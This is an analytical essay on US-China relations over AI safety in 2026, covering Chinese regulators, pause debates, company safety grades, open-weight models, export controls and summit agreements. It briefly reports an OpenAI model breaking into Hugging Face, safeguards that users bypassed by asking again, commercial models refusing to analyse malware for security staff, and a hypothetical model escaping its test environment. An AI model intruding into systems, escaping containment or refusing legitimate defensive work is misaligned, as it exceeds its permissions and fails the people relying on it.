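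One would expect a state security minister to start there, so the essay is limited evidence about the rest of the government. Lee's account of the institutions is more informative. The security ministry and the CAC work on control, while the planning and industry ministries push adoption. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The people who work on frontier risks seem to have far less authority than either group. Lee argues that the pressing danger for a Chinese developer is usually breaking the rules on political content, since that can jeopardise future business.

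The models' behavior offers some support for this view. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful questions about cyberattacks less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model that gave Colville the official line on Uyghur culture was a later version of R1. DeepSeek apparently put more effort into shaping political answers than into preventing misuse, or at least had more success with it. But R1 dates from 2025, and Concordia AI has since found that Chinese safeguards against misuse are improving.

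If the CAC's filing process required a test for loss of control or for whether a model helps users build weapons, that would be good evidence that Beijing's priorities had shifted. It would be even better evidence if a model met the CAC's political requirements but the CAC still kept it off the market because it was dangerous in some other way.

### Whether Beijing would keep a promise

Some American sceptics of cooperation, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that Beijing would keep a robust commitment and suspect that it may use safety talks to win looser chip controls. On this view, it hardly matters whether Chinese officials sincerely fear AI, because a government can fear an accident and still cheat on an agreement if it expects the other side to cheat or if cheating would give it the lead.

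Remler's report makes the most detailed argument from China's institutions. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the army access to commercial advances, and no company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse. Remler calls Chinese AI governance "an instrument of political control" and thinks Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what the term means at home. Remler describes people in the AI safety community who favour cooperation as "willfully ignorant" of this.

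Some of this evidence is selective. Remler illustrates version 2.0 of TC260's framework with two of its risks, "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety", and not with its warnings about weapons of mass destruction. Remler also mostly sets aside uncontrolled AI behaviour, because the report concentrates on dangers from Party rule. That is reasonable for a study of national security, but advocates of cooperation think the two governments' interests overlap most on loss of control.

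The laws that Remler cites would let Beijing run a secret project inside a private company while publicly observing a pause. They would also let it stop a Chinese company from training a model, which Washington might find harder to do to an American one. The laws don't show which of these Beijing would choose.

Beijing has an obvious motive to use safety talks to ask for better chips, as some suspect. Alibaba and DeepSeek have acknowledged that chip shortages hurt them, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with the US might be widening. But the motive doesn't show that Beijing has made such a demand, and American negotiators can refuse one.

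The usual reply is that talks need not rest on trust, because under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" a broken promise would do the other side little harm. That holds for exchanging warnings or test methods, but not for an agreement such as a pause, in which each country gives something up because the other does.

### Would China join a pause?

Several leaders of American AI companies called for slower development in the summer of 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed a petition calling for the same after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Beijing said little until 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier". Amodei argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. He wanted to protect that lead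 with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on "distillation", the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones.

Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". President Trump rejected the idea the same day, writing that the only guardrail the US needed was a strong and smart president (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who thought the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

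In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) distinguish rejection of a slowdown from scepticism about it. They note that most of the official attacks dealt with how Amodei talked about China and only lightly with pacing itself. They think the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it answers a proposal about technology. In the wider Chinese tech and policy community, many doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang do not claim that the community as a whole is embracing the idea.

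Private conversations are hard to weigh, and the public record since then is less encouraging. On 2 December Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had co-written the 2021 warning about catastrophic self-improving AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead. Gao was one of the first prominent Chinese scientists to describe the danger, yet he won't support a slowdown, so people who agree about the risk can evidently still disagree about the remedy.

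There is little sign of public pressure for a pause in China either. torre.news' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes high levels of optimism about AI among the Chinese public and policymakers, in contrast to much of the West. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, finds that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, and apparently among senior officials too. Both findings can be true, because someone may expect AI to benefit the country and still expect to lose a job to it. A survey question about AI's benefits therefore reveals little about fear of losing control. Polls in China need extra caution, since online panels tend to over-represent city dwellers and respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that the Party promotes.

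People who want a slowdown disagree about how to deal with China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument in the industry that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Amodei wants to maintain the American lead so that American companies have room to slow down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, object that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second. They want a mutual deal, and think the US should encourage one by threatening to throttle China's progress in AI. This approach partly answers the sceptics because it relies on pressure rather than trust, but the two governments would still need some way to detect cheating.

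Jacquesthibs suggests in a LessWrong post that it may also be hard to win support for a pause because Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet take seriously the prospect of AI far beyond them. A company with that outlook would see much to lose from a pause and little to gain. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

The dispute is over whether China's refusal is fixed or depends on the terms. China's response to Amodei's proposal can't settle that, because the proposal combined a slowdown with measures to hold China back. An American offer of equal limits would be a fairer test, but Trump went into the September summit wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Lee reports that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

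## What companies and governments have done

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. By June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges, and some had made them depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The leading Western companies therefore no longer firmly promise to pause alone, even as critics doubt that China would join a pause.

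### Frameworks, tests and grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing safety institute. In the table, "risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders, and "current harms" includes safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy.

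| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | F | F |
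| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | F |

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and all three failed on risk assessment. At least 12 companies worldwide had a framework by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Z.ai's lack of a framework is the hardest of the three to excuse, because it promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments under its older name, Zhipu. Mistral made the same promise and came last in the index, even though the EU has the most comprehensive AI law of the three jurisdictions.

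The Future of Life Institute rated Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta and xAI on current harms. It says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership, which fits the CAC's focus on content.

The index probably makes the gap look wider than it is. It relies heavily on what companies publish, so a company that tests in private gets little credit. Its indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul pledges, the EU's code of practice and the G7's reporting scheme, but not the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. But the index would have counted a published framework from any company, and the Chinese companies had published none.

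Western companies have moved closer on pausing to the Chinese signatories, who never set a level of risk at which they would stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive says he would support one, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. The leading Western companies still test for dangerous capabilities and publish much more of what they find than the Chinese signatories do.

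Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models directly, so it relies less on what companies disclose. It gives each model a risk index for cyber offence, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each index weighs the model's capability in that field against how well its safeguards hold up, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can still have a low risk index.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported early results in which the highest index recorded so far rose within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. In cyber offence, it rose early and then fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer MiniMax, so Chinese safeguards can evidently improve quite fast. The severalfold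 rise that Concordia reported in August 2026 is harder to interpret, because Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July and some of the increase may come from a change in the measure.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could get around DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

### Chinese companies in 2026

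Among Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has made the clearest change. On 24 October it said it had deliberately made its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

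Moonshot gave up some performance for safety when Chinese law did not obviously require it to, which is better evidence of concern than signing a pledge. But K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the same test, so the filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability without reversing it. Moonshot says it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, much as the Western pause pledges now depend on what competitors do.

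Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the weights were available to download by 22 October. Such a delay gives a developer time to find problems while it can still correct them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department by mid-October, but this is weaker evidence than Moonshot's figures until the department has delayed or changed a product.

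### The dispute over open weights

Chinese companies have several reasons to give their best models away. Open release brings them attention, investment and talent, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that it also suits companies that are short of chips, since users run the models on their own computers. Open release has political benefits too, because cheap Chinese models undercut American companies that charge high prices and can spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

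The strategy has worked well commercially. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026).

The main objection to releasing a model's weights, which TC260's framework also raises, is that a developer cannot repair or recall a model once others have copies. The developer of a hosted chatbot can change its safeguards the same day and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Moonshot's method should be harder to undo than ordinary safeguards because users would have to teach the model the missing skills, but someone with enough data and computing power could still do that.

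The gap between open and closed models is also small. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran together in July 2026. According to the security site Lawfare, the two bodies judged Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. If that gap persists, American restrictions on a dangerous capability would work for about half a year before anyone could download something similar.

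Supporters of open models draw a different conclusion from the same fact. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that restricting American developers will not stop criminals from getting comparable models elsewhere. He also does not want a few companies to control the most powerful systems. Security teams have a practical reason to agree. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after July's break-in because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

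Open models give smaller countries access to advanced AI without an American subscription. But a country that builds its services on Chinese models may come to depend on China instead, although Beijing would find it hard to switch off a copy that the country runs itself. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers study this shift in dependence by examining actual deployments.

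The American companies that warn about open models also lose business to them. Leading labs or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months, according to an Axios source quoted in Lawfare. After Kimi K3 appeared, US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied this, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak, partly because Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The labs' commercial motive is a reason to check their claims, but released models are still hard to recall.

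On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malware, and would restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports.

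The draft leaves most of the open-weight business alone. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Concordia AI summarised the draft as "not the end of open weight". The public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

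These controls address some of the same worries about cyberattacks that Americans have, and the commerce ministry said they were partly meant to prevent misuse. They also protect Chinese technology from rivals. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. A government would want that restriction whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted to keep an advantage. China may later adopt "tiered governance" of open models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Rules that kept the most dangerous models from Chinese users too would be clearer evidence of concern about safety.

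### US-China talks from 2024 to September 2026

The Biden administration pushed for talks with China on AI and at first got "essentially a cold shoulder", according to an interview on ChinaTalk. Beijing resented American export controls but later decided it had little to lose by talking. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a matter of national security and technology. The Chinese side treated it more as a way to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

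The United States and China reached their first substantive understanding on AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It had no means of verification, but it was specific, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety entirely, according to the ChinaTalk interview, and the official talks lapsed. But in October 2025, Xi told Trump that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

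At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume official talks through a new AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could start within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), but on 21 July Reuters still described it as planned. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) points out that the White House's account of the summit listed practical gains, while Beijing's presented a doctrine of "strategic stability". Around the same time, the US Commerce Department allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Fudan University (2026).

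The September summit in Washington added a channel for reporting AI incidents and named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the next session would take place by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

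The White House's description doesn't make clear whether Beijing would have to send a warning if a Chinese open-weight model, running on a criminal's computer in a third country, shut down an American hospital network. Beijing might not even know about the attack before Washington did. If a model escaped from a company's own test environment, the government would first have to hear about it from the company, and California's 15-day deadline for such reports is far too long for an emergency channel.

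It also matters which agencies take part in the talks. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan names China's planning agency and the foreign ministry's arms control department as possible leads. The finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, but he says it might keep a coordinating role because a vice minister helped Bessent set up the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support alone yields "a channel rather than a process". In its view, the talks need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and act on what they agree.

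### Shenzhen and the chip controls

On 10 November, Bessent set out a fuller agenda in which he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", since each country would still decide how to use the results.

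Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's position, not as an agreement, and reports no reply from Trump on the subject.

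The two accounts are compatible, since human control of AI in general would include military AI. But although Beijing publicly confirmed the nuclear understanding in 2024, it has not done so for the specific promise that Bessent described. The two governments have no shared text to consult if they later disagree about what their leaders said.

Bessent's wording also varies. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would require a person to take part whenever an air-defence system chose a target, while the last would let a general approve a campaign and leave every later strike to software. "Involved" could mean approving an attack or only watching a screen while it happens.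 Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Compliance would be hard to verify even if the terms were precise. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone needs a human decision depends on its software, which an army can change overnight. AI companies are also moving closer to the armed forces. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. US officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

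On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. He also said that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In his view, this competition did not affect the military understanding.

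Washington is evidently willing to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing while trying to slow Chinese AI down. So far, this weakens the suspicion that talks would lead it to loosen chip controls, though the H200 approvals in May show that US policy can move in either direction. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Wider forums

China and the West have agreed more easily in large forums, usually on non-binding texts. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain's institute has since tested Chinese models such as Kimi K3. At the UN in 2024, the US sponsored a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and China sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each co-sponsored the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. In 2025 the Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance,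 open to all member states. China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, mostly from the Global South. The US and China have agreed less on military AI. Both endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. The US endorsed the text from the next summit, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not, and neither signed the text from the February 2026 summit in Spain. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate American declaration on the military use of AI, but China has not.
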